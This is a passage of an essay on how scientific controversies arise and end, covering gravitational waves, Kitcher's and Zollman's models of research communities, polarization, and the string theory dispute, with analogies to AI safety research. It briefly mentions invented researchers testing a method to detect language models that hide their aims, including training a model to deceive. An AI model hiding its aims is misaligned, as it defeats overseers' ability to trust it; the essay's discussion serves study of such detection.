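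In 2015 much more sensitive instruments detected gravitational waves far weaker than those Weber had reported. Collins called this "one of the greatest scientific discoveries of all time" (Reisz, 2017, *Harry Collins is voting to back scientific values*). A post on the history blog Shells and Pebbles called the detection a serious blow to the stronger versions of social constructivism, the view that scientists produce facts through social processes. The detection is awkward for anyone who thinks that physicists can never escape the regress, but it is less relevant to 1975, when they had to make up their minds without such instruments.

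Weber's problem could easily arise in alignment research. Ana Ruiz and Tom Beck, the invented researchers from earlier, fell out over a test meant to detect language models that hide their aims. To check the test, they would need a model they already knew was hiding its aims. They could train one to do so, much as physicists jolted the bars, but a sceptic could answer that a model that learned deception by itself might behave differently.

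### How controversies end

*Scientific Controversies*, a collection that Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan edited in 1987, is a standard work on how disputes end. In their introduction they list five types of closure: sound argument, consensus, negotiation, force and loss of interest.

Sound argument ended the dispute over continental drift. In the 1960s, surveys found matching magnetic stripes on either side of ocean-floor ridges, as expected if new floor forms at the ridges and spreads outwards. Most geologists who had rejected drift accepted it within a few years. A dispute closes by consensus when people come to agree without an argument that compels them to. Weber's case closed this way if Collins's account of it is right, but Franklin's account would make it a case of sound argument.

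The American Psychiatric Association negotiated a compromise in 1973, when its trustees removed homosexuality from their list of mental disorders but added a narrower diagnosis for people whose orientation distressed them. Opponents forced a referendum, and 58 per cent of the members who voted upheld the decision. The Soviet government used force in 1948, when it suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who believed that crops pass on traits they acquire during life. The end of a dispute is harder to date when people lose interest. In the eighteenth century, natural philosophers argued over whether the true measure of a moving body's force was its mass times its speed or its mass times the square of its speed. Both quantities proved useful, the first as momentum and half the second as kinetic energy, and people gradually stopped asking which was the true one.

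In another chapter of the book, the philosopher Ernan McMullin made a simpler distinction. A controversy ends in resolution when the participants come to agree on the merits, by standards they accept. It ends in closure, a word McMullin used more narrowly than the editors, when something else stops it, such as political authority or a loss of funding. It ends in abandonment when people get bored, grow old or give up hope of an answer. Continental drift ended in resolution, Soviet genetics in closure and the argument about force in abandonment. The difference matters partly because a dispute closed by authority may reopen once that authority is gone. Soviet biologists returned to genetics in the mid-1960s, after Lysenko lost his protector, Nikita Khrushchev.

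Some endings are hard to classify. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control cancer, and two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found that it did not. Martin and Richards (1995), in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, give two accounts of how the dispute ended. One is that the trials refuted the claim. The other, their example of constructivist analysis, is that the cancer establishment closed the dispute by denying Pauling a platform and blocking further trials. Scott, Richards and Martin (1990), in *Captives of Controversy*, report that the New England Journal of Medicine published both trials but consistently refused Pauling and Cameron's papers. Both accounts can be partly true. Two negative trials are a good reason to stop believing in a treatment, and the journal's refusals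 meant that fewer doctors heard the objections to the trials.

### Sociologists against each other

Calling the end of a dispute a resolution means judging that the evidence was good enough, and sociologists disagree about whether they should make such judgements. Merton held that scientists share certain norms, including universalism, which requires them to judge a claim without regard to who makes it. *The political anatomy of controversy in the sciences* (1987), also in Engelhardt and Caplan's collection, describes him as treating almost all conflict as a departure from that norm, except disputes over who discovered something first. This overstates his view, since he thought nasty quarrels could rescue neglected research. But his followers did mostly study how scientists behave rather than the content of their theories. In his 1973 *Introduction* to Merton's collected essays, Storer defended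 this focus as a sensible way for a new field to begin, because it left fewer things to explain at once.

Later sociologists, including Collins, thought that this left out the most interesting part. They believed scientists decide what counts as a fact through controversy, so controversies are the best place to watch them do it. The strong programme, which David Bloor set out in 1976, requires sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. If professional interests help to explain why Pauling believed in vitamin C, the sociologist also has to ask what interests the Mayo Clinic's researchers had. This helps correct the habit that Gilbert and Mulkay found in the biochemists, who looked for hidden causes only in the people they disagreed with.

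If supporters of the strong programme claim that evidence never decides anything, they undermine their own case, because they offer evidence too. Storer traced this problem to older work on the sociology of knowledge. If social experience determines everything people believe, it also determines that conclusion. Scott and colleagues point out, however, that symmetry is a rule of method. A sociologist can set aside who is right while studying a dispute and still have an opinion about it. The rule is useful in an ongoing feud, when nobody can safely assume from the start that one side is wrong.

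### The analyst's own side

Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin were drawn into the disputes they studied, even though they analyzed both sides in the same way. Martin wrote to 51 people in 11 countries about the fluoridation of drinking water. Supporters and opponents replied at similar rates, but only opponents pressed articles and contacts on him. He later sent a draft to the 17 people he had interviewed. Five of the six opponents commented on it, but only two of the eleven supporters replied, both asking not to be mentioned or connected with it.

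Richards had a similar experience with vitamin C. Pauling's institute gave her an office, a photocopier and free access to its files, while the director of the National Cancer Institute offered her an hour with a stand-in. Pauling began citing her work in his lectures, and she eventually wrote to a government agency to dispute its account of the trials. Scott studied a plan to bring live foot-and-mouth virus into an Australian laboratory. Farmers who opposed the plan invited her to speak to them, and the laboratory's supporters accused her of deciding her conclusion in advance.

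Scott and colleagues concluded that an even-handed study almost always helps the side with less scientific authority, because it takes that side more seriously than people usually do. Analysts who start from the orthodox view help the orthodox side. Scott and colleagues based this on three of their own projects, each about an establishment and its critics, plus a few similar stories from other researchers. A study can help one side and still be accurate. Unequal access is a more serious problem, because it affects what the analyst knows.

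Anyone writing about AI safety has the same problem. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed have said much more about the case than the company has, so most of what an outsider can report comes from one side. It is also unclear which side has less authority, so equal treatment could favour either. The companies have the money and the most capable models, but their critics include a Turing Award winner.

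A writer can also take sides through choice of words. When Collins and Trevor Pinch studied research on psychic powers, other sociologists accused them of adopting the parapsychologists' terms. A writer who sorts AI safety researchers into Camp A and Camp B uses labels that Tegmark invented while campaigning for one of the camps.

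## When does disagreement help a science?

Merton thought that even an unfair quarrel could help by keeping a neglected line of research alive. He did not work out how much a neglected line is worth, or when a field would be right to drop it. Philosophers have since tried to work this out with mathematical models in which researchers choose between two options and learn from the results. Real fields are more complicated than these models, but the models show what has to be true for disagreement to help.

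### Forty researchers and two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher argued that a choice can be sensible for each researcher but bad for the field. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that the photographs give any one chemist the better chance, so everyone uses them. If only model-building would have worked, they never find the structure.

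Suppose that a field has 40 researchers and two approaches to a problem. If n people work on an approach, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.9ⁿ) for approach A and 0.3(1 − 0.9ⁿ) for approach B. As people join, these probabilities rise towards limits of 0.6 and 0.3, but each new person adds less than the one before. A researcher working alone has a 6 per cent chance with A and a 3 per cent chance with B, so all 40 choose A, and the field's chance of success is about 59 per cent. The fortieth person adds only a tenth of a percentage point. If 25 people work on A and 15 on B instead, A succeeds with probability 0.557 and B with probability 0.238. Assuming that the outcomes are independent, both fail with probability 0.443 × 0.762, or about 0.34, so the field's chance of success rises to about 66 per cent, even if everyone believes that A is the better approach.

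The gain depends on the size of the field. With 12 researchers or fewer, these formulas give the best odds when everyone works on A. The gain also depends on whether the approaches fail for different reasons. If B can work only in circumstances where A would work too, it adds much less. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed instead that the two methods can't both succeed. Their probabilities of success can then be added together, and the 25/15 split gives an almost 80 per cent chance of success.

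He also assumed that researchers recognise a right answer when they find one. This is a strong assumption in alignment research, where a method might seem to work until somebody tries it on a much more capable system. If researchers can mistake a failure for a success, trying more approaches also gives them more chances to accept one that doesn't work.

Kitcher argued that ambition could get people to work on B. Suppose that each approach carries a prize, and that if an approach succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to win. With all 40 researchers on A, each has about a 1.5 per cent chance of a prize, and anyone who switches to B doubles that chance. In this example, people stop switching once 30 are on A and 10 are on B, which gives the field nearly its best chance of success. Vain researchers therefore do better as a group than high-minded ones who all pick the most promising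 approach.

This fails if an approach needs many people before it produces anything, because one person who switches to it achieves nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher thought laboratory directors could help, since a director who changes approach brings the graduate students along. Schools might also help by keeping enough people on an unpopular approach to give it a fair trial.

When the rivals are theories, working on a false one may be a waste. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the leading theory and its rival are true, adding up to 1. Let u₁ be the value of having had everyone on the true theory, u₂ the smaller value of settling the question after dividing the field, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its present problems if enough people work on it. With enough researchers to give both theories a full trial, Kitcher found that dividing them is better when

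p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, p × u₂ has to exceed only a tenth of u₁. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it has to exceed eight tenths of u₁. The case for dividing a field is therefore strong when the theories are almost equally probable and weak when one is much less probable, though even then the less probable theory may deserve a few researchers. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents. Kitcher was glad that Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists worked on continental drift anyway.

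A field can pursue competing approaches without a feud. A researcher can work on one approach while thinking another is more likely to succeed, and a funder can pay for both.

### The cost of hearing everything

Even if a field starts out divided, the division may not last long enough to help. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists try it, and the two pessimists stay with the old treatment, whose results provide no information about the new one.

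The new treatment is better, but both optimists get mildly discouraging results. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four researchers hear about both results and update correctly. Their probabilities that the treatment is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody ever tries it again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

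Zollman then simulated larger groups. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only the results of two neighbours, while in another, everyone saw all the results. The ring found the better treatment more often, because a run of unlucky results misled only part of the group, but it took longer, because good results also spread slowly. When he compared every possible network of six people, the most reliable ones mostly had just enough links to connect everyone, and the fastest had nearly every possible link.

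*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that Zollman's model gives little support to the idea that two camps help their field by ignoring each other. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the second figure to 51 per cent, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell to about two percentage points with six researchers, and at 53 per cent it vanished. It also shrank when there were more researchers or each ran more trials. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 20 for the connected group.

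Sparse communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the options. A field can't know in advance how much better one option is, because that is what it is trying to find out, so alignment researchers can't be sure they meet these conditions, though they may feel they do. Rosenstock and colleagues add that missing each other's results does the most harm when data are scarce. They would rather have larger trials, more researchers, or people who sometimes test the option they think is worse. They also point to a related model in which biased researchers push their own view regardless of the evidence, and better-connected groups do better.

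One part of Zollman's result survived, which is that a field may settle on a bad option too early unless its members pursue different options for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review in a psychology journal, argues that many apparently unrelated ways of improving a team's solutions work by prolonging this period. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a later overview, Zollman (2025) reports that in several laboratory experiments, groups sometimes solved problems better when their members knew less about each other's attempts. He agrees that diversity matters little when a problem is easy. Stubbornness and confirmation bias can also keep diversity going, but they delay agreement and may split the group permanently.

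### When distrust grows with disagreement

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) produced such a split by changing one thing in Zollman's model. Everyone still sees all the results, reports them honestly and wants the truth, but now the more people disagree with a colleague, the less they trust that colleague's results.

Suppose that a listener hears a report of some evidence E that bears on a hypothesis H. The listener's new belief in H is

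P(H given E) × c + P(H given not-E) × (1 − c)

where c is the listener's confidence that the evidence is real. Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey. If c is 1, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. O'Connor and Weatherall set

c = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between the two people's beliefs in H, P(E) is how likely the listener thought the evidence was before hearing the report, and m controls how quickly trust falls with distance. If the two people agree exactly, d is 0 and the listener accepts the report completely. Once m × d reaches 1, c equals P(E) and the report has no effect.

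Ana Ruiz and Tom Beck, the invented researchers who fell out over a test for hidden aims, can show how this works. Suppose the standard test catches half of all deceptive models and a new one catches either 60 or 40 per cent. Ruiz puts the probability that the new test is better at 0.6, and Beck puts it at 0.2. Ruiz tries it on ten deceptive models and it catches seven, which raises her probability to 0.88. If Beck took her result at face value, his would rise to 0.56 and he would start using the new test. But if m is 2, he discounts her result heavily and his probability rises only to 0.27. Both have moved in the right direction, but they are now 0.61 apart, which puts m × d above 1. As long as they stay that far apart, nothing Ruiz finds will change Beck's estimate.

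Polarization is stable when some people are almost certain of the truth, with beliefs above 0.99, and everyone else is at 0.5 or below and far enough from all of them that m × d is at least 1. Since the distance d can't be more than 1, m must be greater than 1. When m is 1.1, only people who are already very sceptical can't be persuaded, but when m is 2, neither can almost anyone who leans towards the worse option. When m is exactly 1, the group always agrees in the end but takes two or three times as long as it would with full trust.

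Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the simulated communities polarized, 40 per cent agreed on the truth and 10 per cent agreed on the wrong answer. Those shares depend on the settings chosen, so they are not estimates for real science. A more general result is that more distrust leaves more people with the false belief. This gets worse in a second version of the model, where people treat results from a colleague whose beliefs are far from their own as evidence for the opposite conclusion, so the sceptics become more certain of their false belief as evidence against it comes in.

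O'Connor and Weatherall had the dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, in mind. Most physicians think that a short course of antibiotics cures it and that any lingering symptoms come from past damage or another illness. A minority believe the infection persists and treat it with antibiotics for much longer. The majority cite trials in which long treatment did not help, and the minority cite studies in which infected macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Each group has access to the other's evidence but discounts it, the majority suspecting quackery and the minority suspecting the influence of industry. The model shows that such a split could arise among honest people who want to help the same patients, but not that the Lyme dispute arose this way.

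Distrusting a source is sometimes right. In 1954 the heads of major American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively published misleading results about smoking, and scientists who discounted its work were better off. In the model, the trouble comes from judging people's evidence by their conclusions. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others. That rule would have worked well against Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves, but it would penalise a lone researcher who had a better instrument. They also suggest that a neutral group review the evidence, since each side may trust people in the middle more than the other side.

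### Longino's four norms

In these models, researchers only exchange data. Real researchers also object to each other's assumptions, and the philosopher Helen Longino has tried to say when such objections improve knowledge. Her book *The Fate of Knowledge* sets out four norms. A research community must have publicly recognised venues for criticism. It must also have uptake, meaning that its members respond to criticism and sometimes change their views because of it. Critics and those they criticise must share some public standards they can appeal to. Finally, there must be "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that an argument doesn't win because its author is powerful, though expertise still counts.

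Rolin (2021) treats these as norms for scientific communities, separate from the norms for individual scientists. Tone is therefore a poor guide to whether criticism is working. Researchers may be polite in a field that has nowhere to publish an objection, and criticism can still work in a field with good journals and habits even if some members are rude.

Shared standards are the hardest of the four for a young science, which by definition has not agreed on its standards. Rivals may still share enough to make progress on narrower questions, such as whether an experiment was properly controlled. Uptake is difficult because if a field had to answer every objection, a company could stop its work by paying for more of them. The field therefore has to be free to stop answering objections it has already dealt with.

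Longino also wants a field's goals to be open to criticism, but she thinks those goals partly determine which criticisms call for a response. Researchers in AI ethics who say that AI safety is working on the wrong problem are criticising its goals. A safety researcher could be right that this criticism is irrelevant to the next experiment, but the field as a whole would still owe its critics an answer.

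### How much disagreement reaches print

Lamers and colleagues found explicit disagreement in about 0.31 per cent of citing sentences. They searched for 13 sets of words such as "controversy" and "no consensus", both alone and near words like "results" or "theory", which made 65 searches. Two people then read about 50 sentences from each search and judged whether each sentence expressed disagreement. The researchers kept the 23 searches in which both readers judged that at least 80 per cent of the sentences did. They counted both sentences that reject another paper's finding and sentences that only report a controversy among other people.

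| Field | Citing sentences with explicit disagreement, 2000–2015 |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

The tenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but part of it comes from vocabulary. Political scientists write about debates and conflicts because they study them, and the filter didn't remove all of those sentences. Within the natural sciences, rates were relatively high in several fields that study things researchers can't observe directly, such as the distant geological past. Disagreement in the physical sciences and engineering fell by about a third over the period.

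A newer study, *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing, a branch of computer science. A language model sorted the citing sentences and classed 19 per cent as "contrasting", about 300 times the rate that Lamers and colleagues found for mathematics and computer science. Most of the gap must come from the definition. Liu and colleagues count a citation as contrasting if the cited work is a competing method that the new paper improves on. Papers in this field routinely report beating an earlier method's score, and researchers can do that for years without disagreeing about anything important.

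Low rates don't prove agreement either. In *Only positive reinforcement for researchers in some fields* (2022), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman described planning a talk with a more senior professor. When they considered mentioning a weakness in some well-known recent work, the professor said, "We can't do that anymore." Hullman took this to mean that researchers in her areas, human–computer interaction and data visualization, could no longer criticise published work openly outside a few established channels. This is one person's account, but such a custom would make a divided field look united in any count of citations.

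Language models may soon make counts of disagreement in papers harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from papers and had six models write replacements. Only 11 to 17 per cent of the new sentences were contrasting, and the models were usually not critical where the human author had been. As researchers let models draft more of their papers, published disagreement could fall even if researchers disagree as much as before.

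### Signs of a productive dispute

Nobody can measure m in a real field, but we can look for its effects. If a disagreement is still productive, we would expect the camps to cite each other, use the same venues, and agree on tests in advance. We would also expect people to move between camps, and some to make public concessions or criticise their own side. Because customs differ so much between fields, tracking these signs in one field over several years is more informative than comparing two fields.

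Citations are the easiest of these to count. People who ignore a camp's results will probably cite them less, but a citation doesn't show that anyone learned from the work. The sociologists Merton described skimmed their rivals' papers for things to attack, and those attacks would count as citations. A low count may only mean that the groups study different things. It helps to estimate how often they would cite each other if camps didn't matter, and to read some of the citing papers to see whether the rival's result affected the work.

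People who change camps bring knowledge of how the other side thinks. But a researcher may take a job with a rival group for the salary and keep the same opinions. Movement can even deepen a split, because if everyone who doubts a company's strategy resigns, the company and its critics each become more uniform. Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh both left Anthropic and then criticised it publicly, so their departures moved information out of the company but also left fewer doubters inside it.

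An agreed test is better evidence, because the rivals have to say beforehand what would count against their views. In the most thorough kind, an adversarial collaboration, rivals agree on what each side's view predicts and then design a study together. They may still choose a prediction that neither side cares much about, or explain the result away. Yudkowsky and Christiano's forecasts about the mathematics Olympiad were too close for the result to favour either theory by much.

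Conceding a point in public is hard, especially during a feud, so a concession is good evidence that a scientist is listening to the other side. But a scientist may concede only small points, which looks reasonable and leaves the main claim unchanged. A lack of concessions is harder to interpret, because many scientists who change their minds quietly drop the subject.

Criticism of one's own side is rare for similar reasons. In the papers that Liu and colleagues studied, 9.8 per cent of supporting citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with 7.3 per cent of contrasting citations. Someone who criticises an ally's weak evidence is probably judging evidence by its quality. But people also criticise allies for being too friendly to the other side, and that pushes the camps further apart.

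Shared venues give rivals a chance to answer each other, but the rivals may attend different sessions of the same conference. One side may also control the venue. A count of the vitamin C articles printed in the New England Journal of Medicine would miss the papers by Pauling and Cameron that the journal rejected.

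## What did the string theory wars settle?

String theorists and their critics had the same training and posted their papers to the same online archive, but still fought one of the best-known public feuds in recent science. It peaked in 2006 and 2007, after two critics published books for general readers. Physicists still don't know whether string theory describes the real world.

### Why string theory is hard to test

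Physicists have two very successful theories that don't fit together. Quantum theory describes particles and three of the four known forces, and Einstein's general relativity describes the fourth, gravity. Physicists can usually use one and ignore the other, but describing the inside of a black hole or the beginning of the universe requires both.

String theory tries to combine quantum mechanics and general relativity by replacing point-like particles with tiny strings. In *String and M-theory*, the string theorist Michael Duff (2011) compares these to violin strings, with each note corresponding to a different particle. One of these particles is the graviton, which is supposed to carry gravity. This was a surprise, because physicists had invented string theory to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. In 1974 John Schwarz and Joël Scherk realised that an unwanted particle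 in the equations could be the graviton. Ten years later Schwarz and Michael Green showed that some mathematical inconsistencies in the theory cancel out, and many particle theorists began working on it.

Strings are hard to observe because they are so small. In *Guest Blogger*, a review of both critics' books, the string theorist Joseph Polchinski puts the relevant length at about 10⁻³³ centimetres. An atom magnified a billion times would be as big as a coffee cup, but this length would have to be magnified a trillion trillion times to be as big as an atom. No one knows how to build an accelerator that could probe anything so small.

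Physicists could test string theory indirectly if it implied, for example, a particular mass for the electron. But the theory requires nine dimensions of space, so six must be curled up out of sight. They can curl up in perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each giving a universe with different particles and forces. Nobody knows which of these universes, if any, is ours.

### From a magazine column to a feud

Physicists made the main objection long before the feud. Paul Ginsparg and Sheldon Glashow (1986) complained in *Desperately Seeking Superstrings?* that years of effort by dozens of the best theorists had yielded "not one verifiable prediction". Glashow had won a Nobel Prize for his part in the standard model, the theory of all the known particles and every force except gravity. The two imagined schools of divinity taking over the study of strings. They thought that without a way to get testable results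 from it, the theory might be what Wolfgang Pauli would have called "not even wrong". But they also admitted that they still suspected it was correct.

String theorists also disagreed among themselves. In *Thirty years of Erice on the brane* (2018), Duff quotes a 1987 lecture in which he called superstrings the most exciting development in theoretical physics for many years. But he put more weight on the unsolved problems than his colleagues did, and he expected contact with experiment to take longer.

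The argument became a public feud twenty years after Ginsparg and Glashow's column. By then, string theorists had written several popular books about their hopes for a "theory of everything". Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University with a doctorate in physics, thought this publicity was getting ridiculous. He started a blog called *Not Even Wrong* in 2004 and published a book of the same name in 2006. Lee Smolin, who had worked on string theory and on a rival, loop quantum gravity, published *The Trouble with Physics* a few months later.

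The dispute spread to newspapers, blogs and public debates. Nautilus' *The Admiral of the String Theory Wars* (2015) reports that a Harvard physicist publicly compared Woit to a terrorist and called for his death. The archive where physicists post their papers stopped Woit from adding links to his blog. At a debate in London in 2007, Duff told the audience that there were two Lee Smolins, a reasonable one he hoped to have a drink with and an unreasonable one who had written the book. Woit's blog reported Duff as saying that the trouble with physics was people like Smolin. When a reader of the transcript objected, Woit replied that someone in the audience had interpreted Duff in precisely this way. The exchange fits the last step of Merton's sequence, in which people answer a stereotype of what their opponents said.

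### The charge that it predicts nothing

Woit wrote in 2001 that no conceivable experimental result could falsify string theory. Some critics say the same about Yudkowsky's arguments on superintelligence. Not all of string theory's critics thought this was fatal. Gerard 't Hooft, another Nobel laureate, agreed that the theory had made no definitely testable predictions but saw nothing wrong with that, because respectable theories could not yet make such predictions. Even Woit conceded in his book that physicists speculate all the time, and that a speculation counts as science if a large part of the community finds it reasonable.

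Duff replied that good ideas often go a long time without evidence. If ten years without proof was too long, he wrote in 2011, physicists would also have to reject gravitational waves, proposed in 1916, and the Higgs boson, proposed in 1964. His argument looks better now, because experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012 and gravitational waves in 2015. But Duff's list also included extra dimensions and supersymmetry, which still have no experimental support, so we can't tell from it how often such ideas are eventually confirmed. Experimenters also knew fairly precisely what to look for in the two successful cases, because the theories behind them made specific predictions.

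Polchinski suggested that string theory might already have made contact with observation. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg argued that if there are very many possible universes, we should expect ours to contain a small but non-zero amount of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of space. Astronomers found it a decade later. String theory supplies the many universes, so what looked like its worst problem could be a strength. Polchinski allowed that Weinberg might have got the right answer for the wrong reason. Some leading string theorists, including David Gross, disliked the idea of many universes and still hoped to find a principle that would pick out one.

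Supersymmetry was the nearest thing to a test of string theory. Under supersymmetry, every known particle has a heavier partner, and in 1998 Edward Witten, the most influential string theorist, called it a "genuine prediction" of string theory. Many hoped that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would find the partners, but it has not found any. But Schwarz said, also in 1998, that he would not abandon string theory if supersymmetry turned out to be absent, and Brian Greene, who wrote the best-known popular book on strings, pointed out that the partners might be too heavy for the collider to make.

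Smolin complained that string theorists could accommodate a negative result by changing the theory's parameters. They were entitled to keep working on it, but if finding supersymmetric partner particles would have counted in the theory's favour, not finding them has to count at least a little against it. Suppose a physicist thinks string theory is as likely to be true as false, and gives the collider a 30 per cent chance of finding the partners if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Finding them would raise the theory's probability from 50 to 75 per cent, while finding none would lower it to about 44 per cent. The drop is small because string theory never required the partners to be light enough to find.

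String theorists also asked whether anyone else was doing better. Carlo Rovelli is a leading researcher in loop quantum gravity, a less ambitious theory that tries to describe gravity in quantum terms without explaining the other forces. In *A critical look at strings*, Rovelli (2011) called the lack of verifiable predictions string theory's main shortcoming, but admitted that loop quantum gravity was "in no better shape". He added that his condemnation applied equally to every other approach.

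Rovelli's admission weakens the argument that physicists should switch to loop quantum gravity because it is testable, but doesn't make the two theories equal. He pointed out that string theory adds large assumptions about nature, such as extra dimensions, while loop quantum gravity starts from quantum theory and general relativity and is compatible with the four dimensions and the particles we observe. He granted that string theory was far ahead on unifying the forces, where his own theory had nothing to offer. He wanted string theorists to carry on, but worried that a theory can "grow on its own failures" by adding structure to cover each one.

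### The charge of groupthink

Smolin was more interested in why string theory got so much support than in whether it deserved it. He wrote that it was "practically career suicide" for young theorists not to join the field. In his account, string theorists waited to hear what a few leaders thought, above all Witten, and all worked on the same fashionable problems. Woit's *The Trouble With Physics*, an enthusiastic review of Smolin's book, repeats his reports that major string conferences never invited people who worked on alternatives to speak, and that someone at one of them greeted him with "We've been worried about you."

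The most convincing part of Smolin's account is about hiring. He wrote that most American universities want 10 to 15 letters about a candidate for a permanent post, and that a few negative ones can sink the application. Someone with an unusual research topic may not find that many people who understand it. A popular approach could therefore keep its lead even if every letter were honest and no one were arrogant. Woit added that string theory takes so long to learn that people find it hard to give up.

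Polchinski accepted that the social pressures Smolin and Woit described exist and were worth thinking about, but he thought that most of what they blamed on sociology was "really a difference of scientific judgment". He argued that string theorists included plenty of stubborn contrarians who could have moved to other areas of physics if those had looked more promising. He also corrected one of Smolin's examples of deference. Smolin had quoted Witten's pessimism about reconciling string theory with dark energy, but at the same meeting Witten's former student Eva Silverstein had presented a solution.

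Leading researchers in cosmology and particle physics had also begun to use ideas from string theory. This is fairly good evidence for Polchinski's view, because established scientists in other fields have little reason to fear a string theorist's recommendation letter. It is weaker evidence about people looking for their first job.

The Mail on Sunday, a British newspaper, claimed in its review of Smolin's book that of hundreds of research appointments at American universities since 1990, only three had gone to people outside string theory. Duff replied that his former department at Michigan had made its last two permanent appointments in theoretical physics outside string theory, as had his own department at Imperial College London for 7 of its 12 since 1990. These examples discredit the newspaper's figure, but evidence from two departments that Duff happened to know doesn't show what chance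 a young critic of string theory had elsewhere. He also conceded that the field was "not immune from the pressure to conform", especially in the United States.

Several string theorists told the critics to come up with something better. Clifford Johnson promised in his blog post *More Scenes From the Storm in a Teacup, VI* that theorists would drop string theory "like a hot ton of bricks" if someone showed them a more promising idea. That is a reasonable standard for choosing what to work on, but it is a partly circular answer to Smolin, who argued that alternatives had stayed undeveloped because so few people could get paid to develop them.

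Smolin's remedy was to encourage many approaches when the evidence can't decide between them. Kitcher's model implies a similar policy when the rivals are about equally likely to be right. Smolin thought some alternatives were as promising as string theory, but most string theorists disagreed. Perhaps both sides could have accepted the same rule for dividing up jobs while still disagreeing about how many should go to string theory.

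### The court of popular opinion

Duff accused critics who had lost their case in science of trying to win it in "the court of Popular Opinion". He thought physicists should persuade each other in journals. His best example of how the public can misjudge science is Garrett Lisi, a physicist without a university post who announced a theory of everything in 2007. British newspapers called him a surfer who had stunned physicists, and Smolin praised his work. Jacques Distler and Skip Garibaldi then proved the theory could not contain the three families of particles found in nature. Duff complained that Physics World, a magazine for physicists, kept describing the response to Lisi as mixed and never mentioned their paper.

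The critics went public because string theorists had done so first. Smolin and Woit said they were correcting popular accounts of triumphant progress. The physicist Sean Carroll disagreed with both books but welcomed them in *The String Theory Backlash* (2006), saying it would be patronising to hide arguments from outsiders until all the experts agreed.

Physicists who had not taken a side had some reservations about the critics. Kannan Jagannathan (2006), in *Not Even Wrong; The Trouble with Physics*, said he had no strong stake in string theory. He thought that Woit needed to control his rhetoric better to make a case for widespread dishonesty, and that Smolin had squeezed the history of physics into thirty-year blocks to make his own generation look like a failure. For comparison, he read a book by Lisa Randall, a physicist who knew the string theorists well but was not mainly one herself.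 She did not seem to have seen a problem in the cultish behaviour that alarmed Smolin and Woit.

### A dominant school on the defensive

Both sides argued about what counts as science as well as about string theory. *Contested Boundaries* (Ritson and Camilleri, 2015) studies this dispute as boundary work. Critics held that a scientific theory must make falsifiable predictions. They compared string theory to theology, and the cosmologist Lawrence Krauss compared it to intelligent design in a 2005 New York Times article.

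String theorists loosened the demand for testable predictions in several ways. Some said that a theory only has to be testable in principle. Others counted gravity as a prediction, although it was known long before string theory, and suggested that physicists on another planet might have discovered string theory first. Leonard Susskind rejected the demand altogether. He called the critics the "Popperazzi", after Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, and said that scientists should decide what counts as science.

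They also disagreed about how a good scientist behaves. Daniel Friedan, a critic, wrote that recognising failure is an essential part of science. Gross closed a 2003 string theory conference with Winston Churchill's advice never to give up. Both are good advice in some circumstances, but a physicist can't use either to determine whether string theory has failed.

Ritson and Camilleri's main point is that the string theory wars reversed the usual roles. In most boundary disputes, established scientists set a strict standard to keep out a fringe group, such as believers in parapsychology. String theorists were the dominant school but had to defend themselves, so they argued for a looser definition of science while their critics argued for a stricter one. This fits Gieryn's claim that people draw the boundary of science where it helps them.

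In *The Many Dimensions of the String Theory Wars* (2016), Sophie Ritson argued against dividing the participants into two camps. She sorted the points of conflict into debates about philosophy, sociology, technology and methodology, and found a variety of positions on each. 't Hooft, for instance, criticised string theory but disliked taking the argument to the public, while Gross and Susskind both defended it but disagreed about other universes.

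The philosopher Cabrera thinks much of the puzzle disappears if we separate pursuing a theory from accepting it. A physicist may have good reasons to work on string theory, such as the problems it has solved, without having good reasons to believe it. Polchinski could then be right about where to put effort, and Woit could still be right that nobody has shown the theory to be true.

### Did the feud cost string theory its funding?

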